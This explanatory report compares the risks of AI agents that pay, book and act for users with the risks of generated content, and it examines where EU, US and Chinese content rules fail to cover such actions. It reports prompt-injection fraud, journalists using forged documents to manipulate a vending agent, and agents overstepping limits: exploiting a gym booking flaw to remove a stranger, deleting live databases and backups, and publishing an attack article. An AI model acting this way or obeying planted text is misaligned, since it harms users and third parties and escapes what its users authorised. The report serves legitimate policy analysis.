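# When AI acts on money, accounts and major life decisions: how the risks differ from generated content and where existing rules fall short

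## What changes when an AI system acts instead of writing?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. A person then reads the result and decides whether to use it. An AI agent is a system that receives a goal, chooses the steps itself and carries them out through other software, such as a payment or booking service. Both usually use the same kind of model, but an agent's output can go straight to a bank, a shop or a clinic, so money may have left an account before anyone looks at the output.

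Most of the law that applies to AI agents was written before they existed. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, trace the difficulty of applying it to the assumption that regulators can hold people responsible for what they control. An agent that makes and carries out decisions without human intervention can break this link between control and responsibility.

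### From answer to action

A large language model, the type of generative model behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, starts from a piece of text called a prompt. The model calculates how likely each word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Someone who asks how to cut an electricity bill gets a page of advice, which has no further effect until somebody acts on it.

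An agent wraps the model in a second program. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe this "scaffolding" as usually a simple piece of software. It writes prompts for the model and converts the model's replies into commands that a browser or another service can execute. Paying an electricity bill might go like this:

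1. The user sets a goal, "pay the household bills when they fall due". The scaffolding passes it to the model with a list of the tools available, such as e-mail search, a web browser and a payment service.
2. The model replies with text in a fixed format, in this case a request to search the inbox for the electricity company's name. The scaffolding recognises the format and runs the search.
3. The bill comes back to the model as more text. The model compares the amount with last month's and plans the next step.
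4. The model produces a request to pay. The scaffolding calls the payment service with a stored card or login, and the service moves the money.
5. The confirmation, or an error message, returns as text. After an error the model can try another route.

In the fourth step, the model produces text, just as it does when it writes advice, and the scaffolding uses stored credentials to turn that text into a payment. Volunteer programmers showed in 2023 that model output could be turned into actions, with open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI. These projects usually got stuck, but according to Toner and colleagues, they showed that generating text and taking actions may be much closer than people had assumed. An agent confined to the internet can still affect the physical world by ordering goods to an address or hiring people through a job platform.

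Toner and colleagues distinguish agents from other software by degree, using four traits: the complexity of a system's goals, the complexity of its surroundings, its independence in planning and adapting, and how directly it acts. Direct action matters most for money and accounts. A chatbot that coaches a human hacker rates low on this trait because the human decides what to put into practice.

The loop also gives attackers a new way in. The user's instruction, the web page and the bill all reach the model as text, and the model can mistake one for another. Prompt injection is text planted in a web page, e-mail or document that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from RUSI, the British defence and security institute, gives an invented example. A very small business lets an agent settle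 routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster e-mails an invoice containing hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money to that account. The owner has not clicked on or approved anything. If a chatbot had only summarised the invoice, the owner would still have had to make the payment and could have noticed the new account number.

### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

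Reed and colleagues write that an agent adds three abilities to a language model. It selects and adapts the means of reaching its goal, can call on tools and other AI systems, and acts directly on outside systems. They therefore distinguish "goal autonomy", which only the human user has, from "solution autonomy", which the user hands to the agent. A user who asks for the cheapest broadband contract has chosen the goal, but the agent chooses which sites to search, what personal details to enter and which contract to take. Those choices can surprise the user even when the goal was clear.

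Few goals are perfectly clear. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) borrows an example from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify whether the agent may use any platform, how often it must report back, or whether it may pass work to other agents. These are questions about the agent's authority, which is what the user has expressly or implicitly permitted it to do. A human assistant would fill most of these gaps using habit and common sense.

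Newer products also blur the distinction by suggesting tasks themselves. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, advertises personal agents that "find ways to help before you ask". One example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is an agent that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user never set that goal and at most had a general wish to save money. The claim that only the human chooses goals therefore holds for the broad aim, but is much weaker for the smaller aims that lead to particular e-mails and payments.

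Reed and colleagues see no change in who is responsible when software only analyses and presents information, because a person makes the final decision. They qualify this with "in theory at least", because people may drift into approving whatever the software suggests.

### Two cases and five parties

People can use agents to pay, buy or book things on their behalf. Institutions can use them to help make decisions about people, such as whether an applicant gets an interview, a borrower gets a loan or a patient gets care. The law treats these two uses very differently. Kolt counts LinkedIn's AI hiring assistant among the products already on the market. Companies can also build agents into their own operations with tools such as Presence, which OpenAI (2026) introduced in July for agents that use company systems and take approved actions in customer service and internal work.

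A person who uses a shopping agent chose it and can switch it off, but a job applicant did not choose the employer's agent, usually cannot stop it and may not know it exists.

Five parties appear in both cases. The developer builds the underlying AI model. The provider offers the agent to users (the EU's AI Act defines "provider" in its own way). The user is the person or business for whom the agent acts. The institution is the bank, shop, clinic, employer or public body that the agent deals with or works for. A third party is anyone affected by the agent's action who is neither its user nor its provider.

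| Party | Agent acting for a person | Agent helping an institution decide |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company that built the model | Company that built the model |
| Provider | Company offering the personal agent | Company selling the tool, or the institution if it built its own |
| User | The account holder or shopper | The employer, lender or clinic |
| Institution | The bank, shop or clinic at the other end | The same employer, lender or clinic |
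| Third party | For example, someone whose data is in the user's inbox | The applicant, borrower or patient |

One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI and Meta, for example, both develop and provide their own personal agents. In other products the chain is longer, and parties further from the developer know less about the model. Developers know the weaknesses of their models but not how people will use them, according to Reed and colleagues. The firms that adapt a model for a particular purpose are often smaller and less technically capable, although the harm occurs in the settings they build for. Users know best what they want the agent for, but may never hear about failures the developer has already seen.

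### What personal agents could do by the end of 2026

Agents have improved quickly. At the May 2024 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants asked an agent to reserve a specific book at a specific library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser to order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights. Kolt treats Operator as a turning point. A successor released later that year asked permission before making online purchases, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Sherwood News that it refused high-risk tasks such as banking.

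By late 2026 finance had become a selling point for AI assistants. Hong (2026) reported in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that in August the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to assistants including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Customers could have an assistant analyse a portfolio, set up a savings plan or place a trade. They had to approve the trades themselves, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

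Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September. It was one of the first mass-market agents from a major technology company, according to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026). Muse is free for most purposes. It fills in forms, books travel, negotiates on the user's behalf and keeps working after the user closes the app. At checkout, a payment service run by Stripe can generate a single-use card number. In its own description of the product, Meta (2026) promises that Muse asks before sending an e-mail or making a purchase, that it uses passwords without being able to see them, and that a separate agent called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Hong reported that users can also link their bank accounts through the financial data company Plaid, so that Muse can give guidance on balances, transactions and investments.

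OpenAI's answer, Dots, launched later in September for subscribers paying at least $100 a month. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that the company extended Dots to the $20 plan and to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area on 2 December. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and can take on standing assignments, such as watching an internet bill for price rises. With permission, it can fill in the user's saved website logins. Only US subscribers can have a Dot pay through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment service for agents, and they still approve every purchase, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

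*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, November 2026) describes the fixed sequence of steps in a Wallet purchase. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, total and card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint check, and the service records what the user allowed the agent to buy. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number.

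Scalable Capital, Meta and OpenAI all made their agents stop for a person's approval before making trades or purchases. Constantin reported that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely and set limits on spending, categories or time periods instead. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that the largest banks in the United States also limit outside agents, which can see accounts but not move money on their own.

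### How many people use them

AI systems that act could reach a huge number of people. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, many of whom already use it to decide what to buy. Retailers are preparing for these shoppers. Tesco, Marks & Spencer, John Lewis and JD Sports joined the British launch of Dots, according to Business Quarter's *British retailers explore AI-powered shopping channels* (2026).

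John Lewis has also supplied the most quoted figure for growth, a rise from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year, but sources differ on what it measures. RUSI describes it as searches coming from AI agents. The News International's *UK retailer John Lewis sees 8-fold rise in AI shopping* (2026) describes it as the share of customers who used tools like ChatGPT to search for products, which would mean that people asked a chatbot for suggestions and did the buying themselves. Under both descriptions, the figure measures searches rather than purchases.

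Other figures suggest slow uptake. In August, Illingworth (2026) reported in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* that about half of American adults had ever used an AI chatbot, and that card data from the American bank PNC suggested about 2% of households paid for an AI subscription. That share had more than doubled in a year. The low share of subscribers limits the audience for Dots, which needs a paid plan, more than the audience for Muse. In a Bank of America survey, 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping, according to Sataua (2026) in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*. Only one in ten consumers trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval, according to an Accenture survey covered by Hale (2026) in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*.

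Analysts mostly see this as an early market. MediaPost's *Growth Of Sophisticated AI Use By Consumers Lags* (2026) reported in July that Stagwell's National Research Group had found that most AI users know little of AI's potential beyond basic search. The Oman Observer wrote that agents were popular with programmers in September but had "yet to catch on widely". Most people probably do not use an agent yet, though none of these figures directly measures how many people let one spend their money.

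### A household example

Suppose a person gives an agent a debit card and access to a bank account and an e-mail account, and asks it to pay the household bills, keep the savings at the best available rate and manage medical appointments. Even these routine tasks leave the agent with decisions that the user has not made. A bill may be wrong or forged. Moving the savings to a higher rate means opening an account in the user's name, and may require locking the money away for a year. An earlier appointment may be at another clinic, which will ask the reason for the visit.

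The credentials also give the agent more access than its tasks require. Many websites send password resets by e-mail, so an agent with access to the inbox could get into accounts the user never mentioned. The inbox contains messages from relatives and colleagues too, who have not agreed to the agent's access.

Both cases can occur in this household. The bank may use its own agent to vet the application for a new savings account, and the clinic may use one to rank appointment requests. The user of the household agent is then a third party to the bank's and the clinic's agents.

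No mainstream product did this whole job unattended in December 2026. Muse could read the balances and a Dot could watch the bills, but both needed the user's approval before spending, and the banks' restrictions would have impeded a transfer of savings. The example assumes products slightly more advanced than those on the market, with the user setting limits instead of approving each payment.

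## How do the risks of action differ from the risks of generated content?

Generated content usually does harm through a person who believes it, acts on it or passes it on, while an agent can do harm directly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that many rules for AI assume a human user always stands between the system and its effects, and that agents break this assumption by definition.

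### One fraud, two products

The British shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026. The retailer Next bought it, and the brand's own website disappeared. Fraudsters set up copies of the site to catch customers still searching for it. In June, according to RUSI, the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported that some of these copies were appearing in ChatGPT's answers to shopping questions.

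A shopper who received one of those answers had not yet lost anything. They still had to open the site, trust it and enter their card details, and a strange web address might have put them off. An agent told to buy a pair of loafers could go from search to payment by itself, and the user might discover the fraud only when the shoes failed to arrive. Requiring the user's approval might not prevent this, because the approval screen would probably show the right shoes at a believable price.

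| | Generated content | Action by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Must a person believe or use it first? | Usually | No, unless the agent has to stop for approval |
| When is the harm complete? | When someone acts on the content or publishes it | When the bank, shop or other service carries out the command |
| Can anyone undo it? | A reader can ignore a bad answer, but nobody can recall every copy of an image | A shop may take goods back, but a transfer to a fraudster or a deleted record may be gone for good |
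| Whose authority does it use? | None, because the person who acts on it uses their own | The user's, through stored logins and cards |
| Who suffers? | The reader, or the person whom the content shows or describes | The user, the institution, or a third party such as another customer |
| How does it come to light? | Someone reads or sees the content | Often only through the effect, such as a bank statement or a missing booking |

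### Where the contrast fails

Most rows of the table have exceptions. Content can be harder to undo than an action, and it can hurt people who never used the software. For example, someone may use generative AI to make a sexual image of a real person and publish it without consent. The image harms that person even if every viewer knows it is fake, and copies can circulate for years after the first website takes it down. By contrast, if an agent orders the same groceries twice, the shop can refund the second order.

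Generated content can also do as much financial damage as an action. A reader who buys a worthless investment on a chatbot's recommendation can lose their savings, just as they could if an agent bought it for them.

Some agents also publish content themselves. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which an agent wrote and published an article attacking a volunteer on a software project who had rejected its contribution. The article damaged the volunteer's reputation, as any other hostile article might, but apparently no person had decided to publish it.

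Even in these cases, a person decides whether to act on the content, such as the person who publishes the fake image or the saver who invests. That person can first stop to think or ask a friend, and a court can later consider who made the choice. With an agent, the user's last decision may be a general instruction from weeks earlier. The difference is partly one of degree, since a saver who follows every tip without checking it has given up most of this protection.

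An agent also acts with the user's authority, which generating content does not require. A chatbot can offer an investment tip without any power over the user's account, but an agent pays with the user's own card or login, so the checks that keep strangers out of the account do not stop the payment.

Interrupting an agent can itself cause problems. Gardhouse and Oueslati warn that agents may take irreversible actions, with no clearly defined "safe state" to return to. Stopping a chatbot halfway leaves the user with an incomplete answer, but stopping an agent while it moves savings between banks may leave them with the old account closed and the new one not yet open.

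The experiments and incidents so far involve ordinary mistakes, manipulation by outsiders, and agents that pursue the user's goal by harmful means. It helps to separate these causes because a more capable model should make fewer mistakes but may also find more loopholes.

### Honest errors

Anthropic's *Project Vend* provides one of the most detailed public records of an agent running a business. In spring 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the evaluation company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and also acted as its wholesaler, though the agent didn't know the wholesaler was Andon Labs.

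The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, but the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking their cost. The shop's value fell most steeply because the agent made a large purchase of metal cubes and then sold them at a loss. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

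An agent's work mixes the risks of action with those of generated content. For a while the agent also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. This was an error of content, because customers had to act on it before any money went to the wrong place.

Some of the errors were unlike any a human shopkeeper would make. On 31 March the agent referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic does not know what caused this. A shop owner who had planned only for ordinary mistakes, such as wrong prices or late orders, would have had no safeguard against these errors.

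The second phase went much better. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a move to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, along with better tools that let the agent see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and browse suppliers' websites. New instructions also made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and Anthropic counts these checks among the most effective changes.

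Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to supervise the first. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the chief executive. The two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Any product that uses one agent to check another could have this weakness if both share a model.

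The agents got better at trading but still could not reliably tell what they were allowed to do. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of 400 pounds of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper agent offered a staff member a security job at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay was well below California's minimum wage.

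The improved results also depended on human help. Anthropic gave the agent no access to a payment interface, so that it had to check with a person before buying anything. Phase two therefore provides little evidence of how the agent would have performed if it could make payments itself. Both phases used models from 2025, and current models probably make fewer of the simple pricing errors.

### Poor bargains that nobody notices

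A badly negotiated price is harder to spot than an incorrect one. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got a $100 budget. Their agents then spent a week advertising, haggling and closing deals on Slack without consulting them.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Because models were assigned at random, differences in the results could be attributed to the model rather than to the person or the goods. Participants did not know about the model comparison, or which market's deals would be carried out, until they had filled in a survey. They then exchanged the goods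 from one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a user roughly an eighth of the price on each trade. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

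Participants hardly noticed the difference, rating Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling the agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference, so users could not make up for a weaker model with firmer instructions.

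The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the model, trading cheap belongings with colleagues, so the amounts may not apply to ordinary shops. Their failure to notice seems more likely to generalise, because they saw all four sets of results before ranking them, whereas an ordinary shopper sees only the deal their own agent made.

### Manipulation by outsiders

Anthropic's employees had talked the first shopkeeper into giving discounts and even giving away a tungsten cube. In mid-November 2025, the company offered the shop to a tougher group, the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. Nearly 70 journalists could talk to the agent during the three-week trial. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, describes the trial in an article that To Vima republished.

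The first version of the shop agent ran on Sonnet 3.7. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a giveaway that was supposed to last a day. Another reporter cited an invented company rule and told the agent to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. The agent also approved buying a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper did return the PlayStation.

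After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added the chief-executive agent. The two agents refused price cuts for a while. Then the first reporter produced a forged company document and fake board minutes that suspended the chief executive's powers and all for-profit sales. Both agents accepted the papers, and everything was free again. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the $1,000 loss to the improved system, but in Stern's account it came in the first week, with the older model.

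These journalists were trying to break the shop, which had no locks or sensors. Anthropic also told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the models its customers use. The trial therefore shows how an agent can fail under pressure, but not how often one would fail in normal use. An agent that deals with the public would still meet people who stand to gain from tricking it, and they could reuse any method that worked.

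Fraudsters already use AI against people directly. RUSI cites a 370% rise in 2025–26 in reports to Britain's national fraud service that identified AI as an enabler. When someone uses an agent, fraudsters can deceive the agent instead of the person. If they use prompt injection, they don't have to talk to the agent either. In one incident that Gardhouse and Oueslati describe, hidden instructions in a web page led an agent to send its user's login details to an outside server.

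The company behind an agent can also steer it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that uses hidden instructions to make its shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. If the Project Deal results are a guide, few users would notice paying a few dollars more.

### Harmful pursuit of the user's goal

An agent can also hurt somebody else while doing what the user asked. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports on an Australian man who wanted a place in a sold-out fitness class. His AI assistant found a security flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The assistant discovered that the system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger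 from the list.

Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), published a statement the day after ABC News broke the story. According to ASD (2026), the user had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it. ASD calls this behaviour specification gaming, meaning that a system meets its literal objective through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intent. The story appears to rest largely on the user's own account, and he has since deleted his blog post about it, so the details call for some caution.

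If the account is accurate, the agent completed its task, and a provider that counted completed requests would have recorded a success. The person harmed had no connection with the agent and might have seen only that their place was gone. Axios reports that agents have also used hacking, deception and other unauthorised tactics in controlled tests.

An outage at Amazon is harder to classify. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, let its coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report covered in The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages involving AI*.

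Amazon disputes this account. It blames misconfigured access controls, which it calls a user error that could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the disruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Fortune (2026), drawing on CNBC and the Financial Times, reports that an internal Amazon document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference to AI before a meeting.

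The two versions are compatible on the main point, that engineers gave the agent more access than it should have had and the agent used it to do something drastic. Gardhouse and Oueslati call the result a regional outage, which suggests something bigger than the loss of one cost-tracking tool. The public accounts don't make clear whether Kiro misjudged the situation or took a destructive shortcut. In either case, tighter access controls could have prevented the deletion.

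### What a small error rate adds up to

None of these trials measured how often an agent gets an ordinary action wrong, but even rare errors can add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a household agent takes 300 actions a year, such as payments, bookings and account changes, and gets 0.5% of them wrong. It would make 300 × 0.005 = 1.5 errors a year on average.

Each action has a 99.5% chance of going right. If errors are independent, the chance that all 300 go right is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%, so the chance of at least one error in the year is about 78%. If the error rate per action were ten times lower, the chance of at least one error would still be about 14%.

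Suppose an average error costs $80 and the user cannot recover 40% of it. The expected loss is then 1.5 × $80 × 0.4 = $48 a year. Many people would accept that loss in return for never dealing with a bill again.

The average doesn't show how the losses are spread. Suppose that 99 of every 100 errors cost $30 each and the last one costs $5,000, perhaps because the agent pays a forged invoice. The average is still about $80. A typical user would have a $5,000 loss about once in 67 years, so most people would find their agent almost harmless. But a million users would have about 15,000 of these losses every year, which would make up more than 60% of the money lost.

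Large losses may also be harder to recover. A shop will often refund a wrong order, but a fraudster will not return a transfer. If users recover 60% of the small losses and none of the large ones, the expected loss rises from $48 to about $93 a year, even though the average error costs the same as before. Either the user or the bank may bear that loss.

One example of such a rare loss comes from PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that a coding agent running on a Claude Opus model deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single command that took nine seconds, TechRound reports. When customers arrived to collect their cars, rental staff could not find their bookings. Backups normally make a deletion reversible, but this agent had access to them too.

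The assumption of independence is also doubtful. An agent that misreads the layout of an electricity bill may misread it every month. If errors always came in runs of five, the expected number would still be 1.5 a year, but only about 26% of users would have any errors, and each of them would have at least five. Errors can also cluster across households. Anthropic warns of cascading effects if many agents built on similar models go wrong for similar reasons. A bank could then face thousands of identical wrong payments on the same day, after months when the error rate looked low.

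The calculation does not apply to manipulation, because an attacker chooses which agents to target and how much to take. The 0.5% figure would hold for ordinary bills and bookings, but not for an invoice that a fraudster had already tested on the same agent.

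## What do rules for generated content require, and why do they miss actions?

The first laws written specifically for generative AI were mostly content rules, which are legal duties about what AI produces or publishes. They grew out of concern about deepfakes, realistic AI-made images, video or sound of real people. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of 40 social media platforms, traces these rules to American state laws from 2019 onwards, such as Texas's laws on political and pornographic deepfakes. Lawmakers in Europe, China and the United States have since added requirements for labels, removal and filters, as well as bans.

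### Labels and hidden marks

Labels counter deception because viewers who know that a video is synthetic can discount it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets three disclosure duties. Companies that put an AI system on the market must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI. If the system generates content, they must also put a machine-readable mark in the output, such as a watermark or hidden data in the file, and provide a way to detect it. Organisations that use AI must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They can leave the label off the text if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

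The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and enforcement began the same day (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the hidden marks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

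China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, go further. According to Gao and colleagues, China is the only country with nationwide rules that require labels on every type of AI-generated content in any public online space. They wrote this before Article 50 took effect, but the EU still requires visible labels only for deepfakes and some texts.

California's SB 942 covers generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must offer a free detection tool, hide a mark in images, video and sound, and let users add a visible label. The law does not cover text. A 2025 amendment moved its start date to 2 August 2026.

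### Removal, platform duties, filters and bans

Labeling a fake sexual image does little for the person whose face appears in it. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 instead makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including deepfakes. It gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The EU's Digital Services Act, fully in force since February 2024, is broader. It requires any service that hosts other people's content to let people report illegal material and to decide what to do about each report.

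The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The UK's Online Safety Act places similar duties on a wider range of platforms, and its rules on illegal content took effect in March 2025. Reed and colleagues point out that both laws require care and skill, mainly through good internal systems, whereas data protection law requires specified results. A platform can therefore comply with both acts even if some harmful posts get through.

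China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply when the model produces its answer. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must prevent output such as calls to overthrow the state. If they find illegal content, they must stop generating it, remove it and correct the model, for example by retraining it.

The newest of these rules is the EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which generate realistic nude or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. It has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), and Jarovsky puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits a company from putting a system on the market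 if its purpose is to make such material, or if its design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. Someone who uses a system breaks the ban only if they use it to make such material, so accidental generation does not count.

### A wrong transfer and a cancelled scan

Suppose a household agent has to pay a roofer €1,200. It copies the account number from an old e-mail about a different job, and the money goes to a stranger. The same week, the user asks the agent to clear Thursday afternoon. It logs in to the hospital's booking system and cancels a scan the user had waited two months for. The hospital's software gives the slot to another patient within minutes. Nobody tricked the agent, and it did not ask for approval in either case.

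| Tool | Target harm | €1,200 sent to the wrong account | Scan cancelled by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and hidden marks | People take AI output for human work or real footage | The bank's software reads the order, and no person does | The booking system reads the request, and no person does |
| Removal on notice | Illegal or intimate material stays online | There is no published item, and deleting the payment record would not return the money | There is no published item, and deleting the cancellation would not take the slot back from the other patient |
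| Platform duties | Harmful posts spread among users | Users do not share posts through a bank's payment system | Users do not share posts through a hospital calendar |
| Limits on output | A model produces forbidden or illegal material | An account number and an amount are lawful text | A request to cancel is lawful text |
| Nudification ban | Someone makes sexual images of a person without consent | There is no image | There is no image |

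Article 50 comes closest to covering the transfer, because the agent's model generated the payment order. But under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the duty to mark output does not extend to short sequences of numbers or letters, messages that pass only between machines, or a web request or browser action that people are not meant to see. A payment order could fall under all of these exclusions. Even if the order were marked, the bank would learn only that an AI system had written it, not that the roofer's account number was wrong.

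Filters miss wrong payments for a different reason. A correct payment order and a wrong one can differ by a single digit, and neither contains anything forbidden. To catch the error, a filter would need information about whom the user owed and what the user had permitted, which the order does not contain. Of these rules, China's interim measures come closest to covering a wrong account number, because they require companies to make generated content more accurate, but that general duty does not get the €1,200 back.

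### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on content rules for agents has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Content rules act on an AI system's output, either before or after people see it.
2. An agent can cause harm without any person seeing an output.
3. Content rules therefore cannot prevent or repair that harm.

The nudification ban does not fit the premise about output. A company can break it by putting an unsafe system on the market, before any customer has made an image. Making an image also breaks the ban, even if nobody publishes it. The argument still holds with a broader premise, because content rules depend on the kind of material a system produces or can produce, and payment orders are not among the kinds they restrict.

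The EU's ban shows that lawmakers can regulate a system's design. They could ask the same questions about payments, namely whether wrong transfers are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome of an agent's design and whether the company has reasonable safeguards against them. But that would be a rule about actions, and the ban contains no such rule.

Nobody sees an output in either household example. That is less true of the agents on sale in December 2026, since Muse and Dots stop before spending money and show the user an approval screen, which is an output. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an agent should identify itself as AI to its user at key steps such as authorisation. But users of these products already know that they are using AI. They need to know whether the account number belongs to the roofer, and Article 50 does not require anyone to check.

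The conclusion that content rules cannot repair the harm is sound. Anyone affected by a breach of Article 50 can complain to the national authority, which can investigate and impose a fine, but a fine does not refund the account holder or restore the scan. The claim that content rules cannot prevent the harm is too strong, because some of an agent's mistakes pass through a person or begin with something published.

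### Calls, posts and fake shops

If the agent phones the hospital instead of using the booking system, Article 50 applies because the agent is talking to a person. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an agent that makes bookings, handles correspondence or buys things must disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Providers often cannot predict whether an agent will deal with people. In that case they should design it to identify itself whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

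If an AI agent phones a hospital to cancel a patient's scan and says that it is software, the receptionist might call the patient before giving up an appointment that took two months to get. That could prevent a mistaken cancellation. If the agent cancels through the booking system, no one at the hospital hears the disclosure. The patient stands to lose the same scan either way, but the disclosure can protect them only if the agent phones.

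The duty to name the user also has a weak legal basis. It appears in the guidelines, which are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Article 50 itself requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI system, so a provider could argue that "I am an AI assistant" is enough. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes the Commission's regulatory thinking on agents as preliminary.

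A footnote in the guidelines contains a more useful suggestion for banks and hospitals. The EU's digital identity wallets, which hold official electronic credentials, could store proof of an agent's identity and permissions. A hospital could then check whether the patient had allowed the agent to cancel appointments, which it could not learn from an "AI" label. But an agent with valid proof of that permission could still cancel the wrong appointment.

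Content rules work much better for what agents publish, such as the article attacking a software volunteer. If an agent published it in the EU today, the agent's provider would have to mark the text as AI-generated. The article might not need a visible label, because that duty covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest and exempts people who use AI for purely private purposes. If the article were unlawful, the volunteer could report it to the website's host under the Digital Services Act, just as if a person had written it. In the UK, the Online Safety Act treats posts made with an automated tool as the user's own content.

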